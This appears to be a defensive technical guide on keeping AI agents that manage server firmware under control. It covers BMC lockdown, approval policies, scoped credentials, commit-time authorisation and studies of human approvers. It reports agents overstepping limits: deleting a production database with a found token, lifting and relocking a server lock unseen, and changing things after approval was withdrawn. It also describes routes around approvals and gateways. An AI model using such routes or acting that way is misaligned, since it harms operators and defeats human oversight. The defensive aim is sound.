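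If an agent submits a wrong BIOS setting to a locked server, it gets an error message and the server is unaffected. The lock itself enforces the restriction, and it also covers settings that nobody listed in advance.

According to Dell's support article *iDRAC9*, callers can still turn a locked server on and off, reset it, set a power cap, run diagnostics and replace parts. They can also use the virtual console, which gives a remote user the server's screen and keyboard. Dell sensibly leaves these functions open so that administrators can keep a locked server running, but an agent that power-cycles 2,000 servers at once causes an outage without changing any settings. An administrator should check for pending changes before locking a server, because the lock does not prevent a restart.

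The operating system also works normally under the BMC's lockdown, so an agent with root access can still edit the boot loader, as Shlegeris's agent did. Dell has extended the lockdown to some network cards, which stops software in the operating system from using altered versions of the manufacturer's tools to install firmware on them.

Supermicro's *What features can be used when System Lockdown is enabled* gives a similar list for its own servers, with two additions that matter for agents. The first is the boot override in the BIOS menu, which starts the server from a different device. The second is "All Vendor tools that have direct access to the device". Makers of storage controllers and network cards supply such tools, and many can install firmware. An agent with root access and the maker's tool could therefore still update a storage controller on a locked Supermicro server, so the operating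 system has to block the agent's access to these tools.

#### Who can lift the lock

One racadm command turns off Dell's lockdown by changing the lockdown value from 1 to 0. This doesn't require restarting the server, unlike turning off Linux's kernel lockdown.

Suppose someone asks an agent with a full administrator's login to turn on virtualisation on a locked Dell server. The BMC rejects the change and returns a message that the server is in lockdown mode. Dell publishes the command that lifts the lock, so the agent runs it, changes the setting and locks the server again. A person who looks at the server the next day sees a padlock icon and assumes that nothing has changed, because only the BMC's log shows the change.

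The login that can lift the lock should belong to a person, or to a separate program that the agent cannot control. Dell suggests unlocking servers at the start of a maintenance window and locking them at the end. During the window, the lock doesn't stop any account with write access from making changes, including one that an agent is using for an unrelated task. Keeping windows short and unlocking only a few named servers reduces this risk. Dell's BMC can also send an alert about changes made outside a window, which would reveal an agent that had lifted the lock on its own.

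A lockdown mode suits servers whose settings rarely change. It is less useful for a team that adjusts BIOS settings every day, because the team will leave the lock off.

### HPE's approval policies

In September 2025, HPE announced approvals for individual actions in Compute Ops Management, its cloud service for managing HPE servers in bulk. According to HPE, the approvals add a verification step before disruptive actions such as reboots, firmware updates and shutdowns.

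An administrator creates a policy, in a format that HPE publishes, naming the approvers and the resources covered, such as a group of servers. When someone asks for a covered action, the service creates an approval request. Each request includes the minimum number of people who must approve it, which is two in HPE's example. With that setting, the policy enforces dual authorisation for restarts and firmware updates, as this reference suggests for changes to many identical machines.

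HPE Compute Ops Management has three built-in roles. According to its security guide (HPE, 2025), administrators have every permission, operators can edit servers and schedules, and observers can only view. According to HPE's *Compute Ops Management Permissions*, only administrators appear to be able to create, change or delete approval policies, while both administrators and operators can approve or decline requests.

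Neither of the two more powerful roles suits an agent. An agent with the administrator role could delete the policy with one request and then restart the servers. The operator role is safer, but it seems to include the right to approve, so an agent could approve another agent's request if somebody had named its account as an approver. Operators also appear to be able to change which servers belong to a group. If a policy covers a group, an agent might be able to remove a server from the group and then update it without approval.

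HPE lets customers build custom roles from individual permissions, which would solve most of this problem. An agent's role could include the right to act on servers but leave out the rights to change policies, approvals and group membership. Someone should then test on a spare server that the agent can't use group membership to get around the controls.

Refusals and unanswered requests need the same kind of test. HPE gives approvers the authority to approve or deny an action, so a denied restart should never reach the server. A request that nobody answers should not reach it either. If actions went ahead after a timeout, an agent could act without approval by sending its request at midnight, when nobody might be there to answer. The test should also establish whether the account that made a request can count as one of its approvers, since that would greatly weaken a policy that requires two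 people.

The cloud service enforces approvals only for requests sent through it. An agent with a login to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can bypass them by sending a reset request directly through Redfish. Organisations that rely on these approvals therefore have to keep BMC logins away from the agent.

Even when the management network is isolated, an agent with a cloud login can restart a server whose BMC it cannot contact directly. HPE's security guide explains that each server's BMC opens an outgoing connection to the cloud service and keeps it open, so that the service can control power and update firmware. An administrator therefore has to set the cloud permissions as well as block the network route.

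### The PocketOS deletion

An incident involving a database illustrates why logins matter so much. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran its systems on Railway, a cloud hosting provider. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

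The agent decided to fix the problem itself. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with the founder, Jer Crane, the agent found a Railway token in an unrelated file. The token had been created to manage custom domain names, but the agent used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

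Crane had given the agent written rules that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what happened, because a model asked to explain its actions writes a plausible account whether or not it gives the real cause. The request itself is better evidence. It included a valid token, and Railway's interface executed it.

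Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or project, but the token the agent used had access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. A token that could only edit domain names would have been useless to the agent.

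Railway also gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the web dashboard, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the request directly. The agent sent its request directly. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay for direct requests too.

Accounts of the backups differ. Crane told ServiceNow that they were on the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Neither source is neutral, since Railway wants to look like a safe host and ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents. Both accounts agree on the token and on the immediate deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirms that Railway restored the data.

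PocketOS got its data back because the provider had a copy, but there is usually no equivalent backup for a firmware change. If the unrelated file had contained a BMC password, the agent could have reached the BIOS settings, firmware and power controls of every server that accepted the password, and nobody could have undone a bad update from a dashboard.

The case also shows that the rights an administrator gives an agent can be much smaller than the rights it ends up with:

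effective rights = rights of the agent's own account + rights of every credential it can read + rights of every further credential those open

An agent's access includes any system it can reach with credentials it finds on other systems. A login to a backup server may look harmless, but if the backups contain an old deployment script with a password for a baseboard management controller (BMC), the agent can log in, read the script and use the password to reach the BMC. Administrators who review only the access granted directly to the agent will think it is well contained.

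### Narrower and shorter-lived logins

The first remedy is to search for credentials the way an agent would. Using the agent's own account on its machine, an administrator can look through configuration files, shell histories, environment variables and old scripts, and move or revoke any credentials they find. The search is tedious and needs repeating, because new copies will appear.

If 2,000 BMCs share one administrator password, a single forgotten script containing the password exposes all of them. Replacing it means changing it on every machine, so people put it off. The logs also do not show who did what, because everyone appears under the same name. Giving each server its own password, held in a password store that the agent cannot open, limits a leak to one machine.

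An agent also needs its own account, so that a person investigating a failed server can tell from the log whether the user or the agent restarted it. HPE's tools attribute every action to the user's account, which Silva considers an advantage, but the log then can't show which of them acted. An administrator can also disable a separate account without locking out the user.

An agent's role should match its task. A read-only BMC account is enough for diagnosis. It also makes the choice of MCP program much less important, because the BMC will reject a PATCH request from any program that uses the account. Agents that look after HPE servers only through the cloud can have the viewer role there and no BMC account.

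Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from a stolen or forgotten credential, but a session timeout does not always make a token short-lived. On Supermicro's BMCs, an administrator can set the timeout anywhere from 30 seconds to 86,400 seconds (24 hours), and it restarts with each request. With the longest setting, an agent that checks a temperature once an hour could keep the same token valid indefinitely. To end a session at a fixed time, an administrator has to send a DELETE request, which can also end another user's session, including that of a misbehaving agent.

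A short session does not restrict an agent that knows the password, because the agent can log in again. Redfish also allows basic authentication, where the program sends the password with its requests and there is no session to end. Several of HPE's published examples work this way, with the username and password typed into the command. An agent that copies these examples needs the actual password and leaves it in the shell history, where later agents can find it.

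A better arrangement puts a gateway between the agent and the BMCs. The gateway is a separate program on a machine that the agent can't administer, and it alone holds the passwords. When the agent sends it a proposed change, the gateway checks the contents of the request against a list, gets approval if the change needs it, logs in, sends exactly that request and deletes the session. Because the gateway checks the contents, it can allow a change to the contact details while blocking one to Secure Boot, a distinction that the Configure privilege can't make.

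Railway's newer connection for agents shares some of these features. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access, and the agent gets a short-lived token with a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The connection would probably have saved the PocketOS database if the agent had been limited to a separate staging project and had access to no other token.

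A gateway has the same weakness if an agent can reach the BMC by another route. HPE's servers can expose their BMC to their own operating system through a virtual network card, so an agent with root access on a server may be able to contact its BMC without using the management network. If it also found the BMC password in an old script, it could bypass the gateway. Owners who don't need that connection can turn it off, and those who do should make sure no BMC password is stored on the server.

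## Binding an approval to one exact change

An agent can make the wrong change even when a person must approve every risky one. The person approves what the screen shows, and the agent runs a command seconds or hours later. The command may do more than the screen showed, or the machine may have changed since the approval. In both cases, the log shows an approval followed by a successful change.

Suppose an engineer approves the command "sh update.sh", which installs a BIOS update on a laptop. If the agent's software records only the command's text, the approval still counts after somebody has rewritten the script to install a different version. It may also count on another laptop that has a script with the same name.

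### Seventeen flawed approvals

Agent products have had flaws of this kind. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories, the notices in which developers disclose flaws they have fixed. The advisories cover the code editor Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. OpenClaw displayed one command and ran a different program, and in another case it accepted an approval for one computer as permission to run on another. Claude Code users could approve a plugin at one fixed version and get the latest code from a branch with the same name. A firmware equivalent would be installing a BIOS update on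 one server when the user had approved it for another.

In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. OpenClaw still accepted an approval after someone had rewritten the approved script or pointed the approved folder's link somewhere else. It also ran an action that was already queued when the owner tightened the policy that had allowed it.

OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories, so they aren't evidence of how common such flaws are across products. The developers classified four of the five outlived approvals as timing errors, and none of the other 12 flaws. A team that tested only for changes between approval and execution would have missed most of the flaws. Each fix added a check for one fact, such as the script's contents or the target computer, so any fact that nobody has thought of remains unchecked.

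### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule, commit-time authorisation. It applies at the commit point, the last moment at which the system can still withhold a change. At that moment, at least one justification must meet all of these conditions:

- Grant: a live approval names this exact change.
- Premises: the facts that the approval relied on, such as the firmware version, are still true.
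- Dependencies: any step that had to come first, such as saving a recovery key, is complete.
- Binding: the request about to run has the approved target, operation and contents.
- Eligibility: nobody has cancelled the task or the route by which the request arrived.

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't apply, but it always needs a grant and a binding. If one approval has lapsed but another still covers the same change, the change can go ahead.

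The conditions must all hold for the same justification, which is stricter than it may sound. These two tests are different:

strict test: there is one justification that meets every condition

loose test: for every condition, there is some justification that meets it

Suppose an engineer approves turning off a server's virtualisation while the server runs BIOS 2.10. Someone then updates the server to BIOS 2.20, and a second engineer approves the same change for that version but withdraws the approval an hour later. A program that uses the loose test finds a live approval (the first engineer's) and a record with the right BIOS version (the second engineer's), so it makes the change even though nobody currently approves it on BIOS 2.20. A program that uses the strict test refuses the change, because the first approval was for the old BIOS version and the second was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro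 found this mix-up only in cases built to produce it, and none of the 17 advisories describes one.

### Agents that lost their approval halfway

In the most informative experiment, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which the owner had given it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent got no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the status.

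This table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change when only the agent itself could have prevented it. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked some of them.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
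| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The numbers without a signal look worse than they are, because the agents had no way of discovering 22 of the 36 changes. They could have discovered the other 14 with tools they already had, but the four models with complete results still made between 8 and 13 unauthorised changes in those 14 runs.

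Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Most of Qwen's failures in the runs with notices happened because it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the owner's change in 34 of 36 runs, and each of the other models did so in fewer than half.

A second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix two real bugs in a Python library and publish the result. When the publishing service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, agents running GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs in which the owner had silently withdrawn approval, and their code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval, it refused all 12. In 11 of those runs the agent then published to a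 separately approved test environment, as instructed, and in one it stopped. A refusal is therefore much more useful when the agent has a permitted alternative, which for a BIOS change might be writing out the steps for a person.

Ordinary measures of success can miss unauthorised changes entirely. In some runs of customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent's first change. Where no check protected the database, four of the five models made unauthorised changes in all 12 of these runs. The official scoring program gave full marks each time because it checked only the database's final state.

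Each of the five models also put two changes, both approved for the same version of a record, into a single message. The first change produced a new version, so the second no longer matched what the person had approved, but LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, made the second change anyway. An agent changing two BIOS settings should put both in one request, so that the person approves them as one change.

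### CommitGate and what it costs

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for applying the rule, runs in front of the component that makes the change. It collects signed statements from the systems that hold the relevant facts and picks one complete justification. That component then repeats the check and makes the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

That last step matters because a fact can change just after a check. One test tried 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised changes against each defence. Rechecking the resource just before writing still let through nine of the unauthorised changes, including all three in which the approval or another required fact changed after the recheck. CommitGate with an uninterruptible final check refused all 12 unauthorised changes and allowed all 12 authorised ones. An ordinary final component that ran the full check itself did the same, so a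 server maker could get the same protection without CommitGate.

When one system holds the approval and another makes the change, checking the approval and making the change cannot be a single step. Instead, the approval system issues a reservation, a permit that expires, works once and covers one exact change. The other system uses up the reservation as it writes the change. A person who withdraws approval after the reservation is issued may be too late to stop the change, so reservations should expire quickly.

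CommitGate added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission check on average. The complete process took about 50 milliseconds, whereas a server restart takes minutes.

Refusals are a bigger drawback. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one in 16 succeeded, because the first change made every other approval out of date. This would rarely matter for BIOS updates on 2,000 separate servers, but several agents adjusting one server would keep invalidating each other's approvals. The policy also tied each approval to the whole record, so changes to a field unrelated to the task led to refusals too.

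Someone also has to decide which facts the policy should include. If it leaves out one that matters, the gate lets through changes that the owner would have refused, and every unnecessary fact adds refusals. The LangChain version took only 187 lines of code, but that count doesn't reflect the work of choosing the facts.

Santos-Grueiro proved the central guarantees in the proof checker Lean. The proofs assume that every change passes through the final check and that the systems supplying the facts are honest. Copilot's raw commands to the Surface controller would have violated the first assumption, because nothing checked commands between the shell and the controller.

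The paper on BSC-R, a rival design, reports that a reimplementation of this approach let through invalid changes at a rate of 44.5% on a set of attack tests. Santos-Grueiro answers that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different final component. The dispute is hard to settle from outside, but it suggests that a gate's protection depends heavily on its implementation.

### What today's agent software does with an approval

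Current tools differ in what they record about an approval. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature matches a person's decisions to the waiting actions by their position in the list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or the state of the outside world before acting. OpenAI's Agents SDK does better because it looks up a decision tied to the particular call and a fingerprint of its arguments. This detects changes to the command but not to the machine it runs on. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't specify what a one-time approval covers.

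Claude Code's prompt shows the command, a short description and a choice of answers. "Yes" approves the action once. Another answer, "Yes, and don't ask again", saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt offers a lasting answer only when it can show everything the answer would allow. A saved rule is standing authorisation, so a user should never choose it for a firmware command.

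These rules match the text of a command, so a saved rule that allows a script would still match after someone had rewritten the script. Rules that forbid a command can miss it, because the agent can often write the same command in another way. For example, a rule against a flashing tool doesn't match if the agent runs the tool by its full path or through a second shell. Anthropic says that such a rule isn't a security boundary around the program. Claude Code protects file access more carefully by confirming, when it opens a file, that the path still leads to the location it checked earlier.

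In recent versions, most interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default, including production deployments and changes to shared infrastructure. None of the entries mentions firmware or BIOS settings. The documentation warns users not to rely on auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

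In auto mode, a user can approve a blocked action by typing a message, but the message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough without the branch name. The approval normally covers one action. This comes close to binding an approval to an exact change, though a model still judges whether the message matches the action.

The user can also write rules that always require a prompt, even in auto mode, such as one for each firmware tool on the machine. For more precise control, Claude Code can run a small program of the user's choice, called a hook, before each action. A hook could compare the full command with an approval record. If a hook allows an action, any rule that forbids it or requires a prompt still applies.

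These controls are weaker on a personal computer than on one managed by an organisation. Without centrally managed settings, an add-on the user installed can approve an action that a rule forbids. An agent with root access might also edit the hook.

#### The mode can matter more than the prompt

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of mode matters. It lists 599 outcomes an agent might cause, such as deleting a file outside its project or reading stored credentials, and identifies who had to take part in each.

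In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the agent needed the user's approval for 279 of the 597 outcomes it could reach. In "Approve for me" mode, it needed approval from another model for the same 279. In "Full Access" mode, it needed no approval for any outcome. The agent could reach almost the same outcomes in all three modes, so switching to Full Access mainly removes the approval check and adds very little reach.

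The name of a mode can also mislead. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a "Plan" mode that restricts file editing, but Chen and colleagues found that the agent could still reach every outcome available in the normal "Build" mode because it kept its shell. Gemini CLI's "Plan" mode, which removes the shell, cut the reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. For firmware, only a mode that removes the shell is worth having, because an agent can reach most low-level settings with a shell alone.

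### Why the model should not decide

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval has to recognise that a change is dangerous, remember the rule, and know whether an earlier approval still holds. It can fail at any of these without intending to disobey.

Copilot missed the danger on the Surface laptop because it treated the scripts as a search for a brightness value. A model can also lose an instruction in a long session, when the software shortens the conversation to save space. Anthropic warns that a limit such as "don't push" can disappear this way, because the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, and recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold. Even a perfectly obedient model can't detect that a person withdrew an approval a second ago.

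Models also judge badly even when they are told the answer. Santos-Grueiro showed the five models a record the system had already marked invalid and asked them to proceed or abort. Qwen proceeded in 207 of 215 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol proceeded in only four, but it also aborted all 54 harmless cases. A firmware gate that behaved like either model would be useless. However, the cautious models probably looked worse than they would be in practice, because the study let them only proceed or abort.

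Agents can also try to get around a refusal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that most of Claude's unintended actions on live websites involved working around a restriction instead of stopping.

The best argument for letting a model decide is that it can detect dangers nobody put on a list, as a good classifier might have done with Copilot's scripts. Fixed rules and a model's judgement combine easily if the model may add approval requirements but may not waive those set by the rules.

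### Spike-Killer and the deleted registry key

Almost nobody has written up how these ideas work on a real machine's system settings. *Spike-Killer* (Zeng and Yang, 2026) is an exception. It describes using an AI assistant to investigate stuttering in the game Counter-Strike 2 on a Windows laptop. A person approved the changes, which covered display settings, start-up programs, power management and other parts of the system. None altered the firmware, but several were similar in kind to firmware changes.

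The team treated each change as a small transaction. The assistant first collected evidence and stated why a change might help, then classified the risk and saved the original value. It made the narrowest change available and read the setting back instead of relying on the command's report of success. After this check, the team measured the effect and decided whether to keep the change.

Each action had a record with these fields:

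- the session and action number
- the hypothesis and the evidence for it
- the exact target, the operation and the requested value
- the privilege needed, the risk and whether the change was reversible
- the person's confirmation
- whether the command ran, and the state found afterwards
- any unexpected side effect, and the final decision

In the most instructive event, the assistant tried to remove one leftover start-up entry for a remote-control program but mistakenly deleted the whole Run key, the container where Windows keeps such entries as separate values. A check afterwards showed that the key was missing. The team rebuilt the entries for Windows Security, the sound driver and an anti-cheat program from a list they had made earlier.

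The goal was reasonable and a person was supervising, but the command's target was too broad. Zeng and Yang conclude that approval is not enough if the target is misleading. They would have software identify the exact object before running the command, and refuse to delete a container when the request was for one value. They would also compare neighbouring settings after the change, because checking only the intended entry would have confirmed that it was gone without showing whether anything else was deleted.

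Their design gives these jobs to a deterministic controller, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. They write that "the LLM is not the policy enforcement point." The model describes a proposed change. The controller then checks the target against a list of permitted objects, saves the old value, requires approval for changes that are consequential or need administrator rights, and compares the result with the request.

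Zeng and Yang had not finished building this controller. Their scripts still restored some settings to fixed values instead of the saved originals, and some early actions predated the record format. The study was a pilot on one laptop, and most of its evidence came from a single day, so it can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. It also could not show that the changes made the game run more smoothly. The study is useful for the one error it documents and the specific rules that would have stopped it.

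### From proposal to read-back

The procedure below combines Zeng and Yang's precautions with Santos-Grueiro's final check. It gives the controller's work to the gateway, the separate program that holds the passwords for the servers' management controllers. Nobody seems to have tested the whole combination on firmware.

1. Propose. The agent states the machine, the setting, the new value and the reason. It doesn't supply a command to run.
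2. Resolve the exact target. The gateway turns the machine's name into a serial number and finds the setting in the machine's own list. It rejects the request if the name fits more than one object.
3. Record the old value. The gateway reads the current value and saves a full copy of the settings where the agent can't edit it.
4. Display. The gateway builds the approval screen from what it has read, and shows the agent's reason separately, labelled as the agent's.
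5. Approve. A person consents through an account that the agent can't use, and the gateway stores the approval record.
6. Recheck. Just before acting, the gateway reads the machine again and compares every field with the record.
7. Apply. The gateway builds the request from the record, sends it and marks the approval as used.
8. Read back. The gateway reads the setting and its neighbours once the change has taken effect, and reports any difference from what the person approved.

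The gateway, not the agent, writes both the approval screen and the final request, so the request can't contain arguments that the screen hides, as happened with Cursor. The agent could still give a misleading reason for the change, so the screen shows that reason separately from the facts.

An agent with root access could alter a gateway running on the same machine, so on a single laptop the firmware has to do the final check. For example, the firmware could accept a settings change only if a signing server had signed it after a person approved it on another device.

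### Turning off virtualisation on one server

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to reduce occasional delays on an HPE database server called db-14. The agent proposes turning off the processor's virtualisation support. This change needs one approval because it can also turn off memory isolation.

The gateway reads the server's serial number, BIOS version and current settings. HPE's response includes an ETag, a short code that identifies one version of an object. It also includes an UnmodifiedETag for the separate object that holds pending settings. Judging by its name, this is the ETag that the pending object has when no changes are waiting.

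The engineer sees the old and new values, a warning about memory isolation and a note that the server must restart. If the engineer agrees at 14:40, the gateway stores a record like this one, in which all the values are invented:

| Field | Value in the record | The approval is void if |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Serial number X4471, known as db-14 | The server at that address reports another serial number |
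| Firmware version | BIOS 2.10 | The server runs any other version |
| Attribute | Virtualization | The request names a different setting or an additional one |
| Old value | Enabled | The current value is no longer Enabled |
| New value | Disabled | The request contains any other value |
| Version tag | A19F for the current settings, 03C2 for the pending ones | Either object has changed since the engineer saw the screen |
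| Expiry | 15:30 today | The restart has not begun by then |
| Approver | J. Moreno, server team | Moreno has withdrawn the approval or no longer has the right to give it |

The gateway also gives the record a number that it accepts only once. Otherwise the agent could reuse the record to turn virtualisation off again after someone had deliberately turned it back on.

A single mismatch voids the approval, even if it looks harmless. Suppose a colleague installs BIOS 2.20 at 14:50. At 15:00 the gateway finds the expected server, setting and old value, but the firmware version has changed. The new BIOS might handle memory isolation differently, and nobody has considered that. The gateway discards the record and prepares a new request. It must not simply correct the version number, because the record would then show that the engineer approved something they never saw.

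The serial number protects against applying the change to a replacement server. If a technician has replaced db-14 and given the new server the same name and address, a check of the name would still pass.

The tag for the pending settings detects other changes waiting for the same restart, which the other fields miss. Suppose a second agent has queued a change that turns off Secure Boot. Virtualisation is still on and the current settings haven't changed, but the restart would apply both changes. The tag for the pending settings no longer matches, so the gateway stops and asks for approval again.

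#### The last few seconds

If every field matches, the gateway writes the new value to the pending settings. It can attach the tag to this request in the standard web header If-Match. A server that supports the header refuses the write if the settings have changed. HPE's example of a BIOS change leaves the header out, so an administrator should test whether a particular server supports it. The tag covers only the settings, so it stays the same if Moreno withdraws the approval, and the server would still accept the write. The gateway therefore has to check the approval itself, as late as it can before sending the write.

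The change takes effect when the server restarts, which requires a separate request. In HPE's example, the body of that request specifies only the type of restart, not which pending changes to apply. The gateway should therefore read the pending settings again and restart the server immediately afterwards. This leaves a gap of about a second in which another account could change the settings. The administrator can nearly eliminate that risk by giving no other account permission to write settings during the gap.

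If the restart can't happen before 15:30, perhaps because the database is busy, the gateway has to remove the pending change. Otherwise the next restart, for whatever reason, would apply the change after its approval had expired.

After the restart, the gateway reads all the settings and compares them with the saved copy. The only difference should be that virtualisation is off. If another setting has changed, which can happen on machines where one setting controls another, the gateway reports it to Moreno instead of marking the job as complete. The administrator can also use the saved copy to restore the old values if the server has problems.

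#### Two approvers and many machines

A change to many identical servers needs approval from two people, so the approver field holds two names and the gateway checks that they belong to different people. The machine field should list every server's serial number, because an approval for "all database servers" would also cover any server added to the group later. An agent with permission to edit the group could then extend the approval itself.

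One consent can produce 2,000 records, one per server, each with its own old value, tags and expiry. If 30 servers no longer match their records, the gateway skips them and lists them for a new request. The approvers avoid 2,000 separate prompts, which nobody would read carefully, and each server still gets only the change that two people approved for it.

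## What a human approver can and cannot catch

In a large 2026 experiment with a coding agent, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Human approval therefore reduces harm, but much less than most people who write approval policies assume. It works better when there are few requests, when the screen shows the actual change, and when the approver has information that the software lacks.

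### How people answer permission requests

Users of Claude Code accept nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The useful figure is the share of bad requests that people refuse. Acceptance rates on their own are little evidence of this because most requests are harmless. If one request in 200 were bad, a perfect reviewer would still accept 99.5%.

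Anthropic measured how well human approvers catch dangerous commands with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the prompt never ran anything harmful.

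The testers refused the planted command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were hastier from the start.

Owners might be more careful with their own machines, where a mistake would harm them. The commands in the study were also easier to recognise than many firmware changes are. Anthropic published the results to justify making its automated reviewer the default, so an independent replication would be useful.

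Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably mean that users wanted something different, rather than that they had caught a mistake. Still, the gap suggests that an administrator will read one request covering a BIOS update, the BitLocker suspension and the restart more carefully than three separate prompts.

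A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked about seven types of action, including changes to production configurations and destructive or privileged commands, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%).

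Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

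The survey relies on self-reported habits from a sample that wasn't meant to represent all developers, and it can't show how many harmful actions got through. Still, it gives little support to the idea that training staff about agent risks will make them read the prompts.

None of these studies tested firmware changes. An administrator who sees a BIOS request once a month may well read it closely, but may also be less able to recognise a bad one.

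### 200 requests or five

Suppose a company's agents send one administrator 200 requests a day, one of which should be rejected. Reviewing them for ten seconds each takes about 33 minutes. An administrator who approved them all unread would be right 199 times out of 200, and might not hear about the mistake until the machine restarted weeks later.

If fixed rules allowed low-risk changes and logged them, so that only five requests a day reached the administrator, the same 33 minutes would allow more than six minutes for each. That is enough time to look up a BIOS version or ask a colleague.

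The filter will sometimes mistake a bad change for a low-risk one, so its errors count too:

share of bad changes stopped = share that reaches the reviewer × share the reviewer catches

All the rates in this table are illustrative. The 5% comes from Anthropic's testers late in their sessions, and the other two are guesses.

| | 200 requests a day | 5 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes that reach the administrator | 100% | 80% |
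| Share of those that the administrator catches | 5% | 50% |
| Bad changes stopped in 100 days | 5 | 40 |
| Bad changes that go ahead in 100 days | 95 | 60 |

Filtering stops eight times as many bad changes, even though the filter wrongly passes one in five of them. If the administrator caught only 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, filtering would still stop about 14 bad changes in 100 days.

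Of the 60 changes that go ahead, the filter passes 20 without human review and the administrator approves the other 40, so an approval guarantees little. Even a 50% catch rate is unacceptable for a change that would destroy a processor or erase encryption keys, so the agent's account should not have permission to make it.

### What the approver sees and knows

A reviewer can study a low-level command carefully and still not know what it will do. For example, a reviewer could have read every byte of Copilot's requests to the Surface controller without learning what effect they would have.

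An approver can understand a command and still not know what it will do on a particular machine. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing the same command, to delete old build files and recompile, in two different workspaces. The approver has to know what the command will do in each workspace and whether the user asked for those effects. The paper proposes a system, Caper, that works out the effects and has a language model compare them with the user's task. For firmware, the equivalent would be to show the laptop's exact model, its current BIOS version and the version inside the update file, none of which appear in a command such as "install latest.bin".

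Many people rely on the agent's own summary instead. This is risky even when the agent is honest, because the summary describes what the agent believes. Copilot could truthfully have described its scripts as a search for the brightness value.

Anthropic found a similar problem with the model that reviews an agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode. When this reviewer could read the agent's messages and tool output, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic now shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. People are probably open to the same influence, which is a good reason to put the facts first on an approval screen and the agent's explanation last.

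Showing the old and new values side by side may also help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review. The diffs may not be the cause, since careful people may both inspect diffs and review commands closely. A firmware request shown as a diff would be one line, "Secure Boot: enabled → disabled", which is much easier to question than a command.

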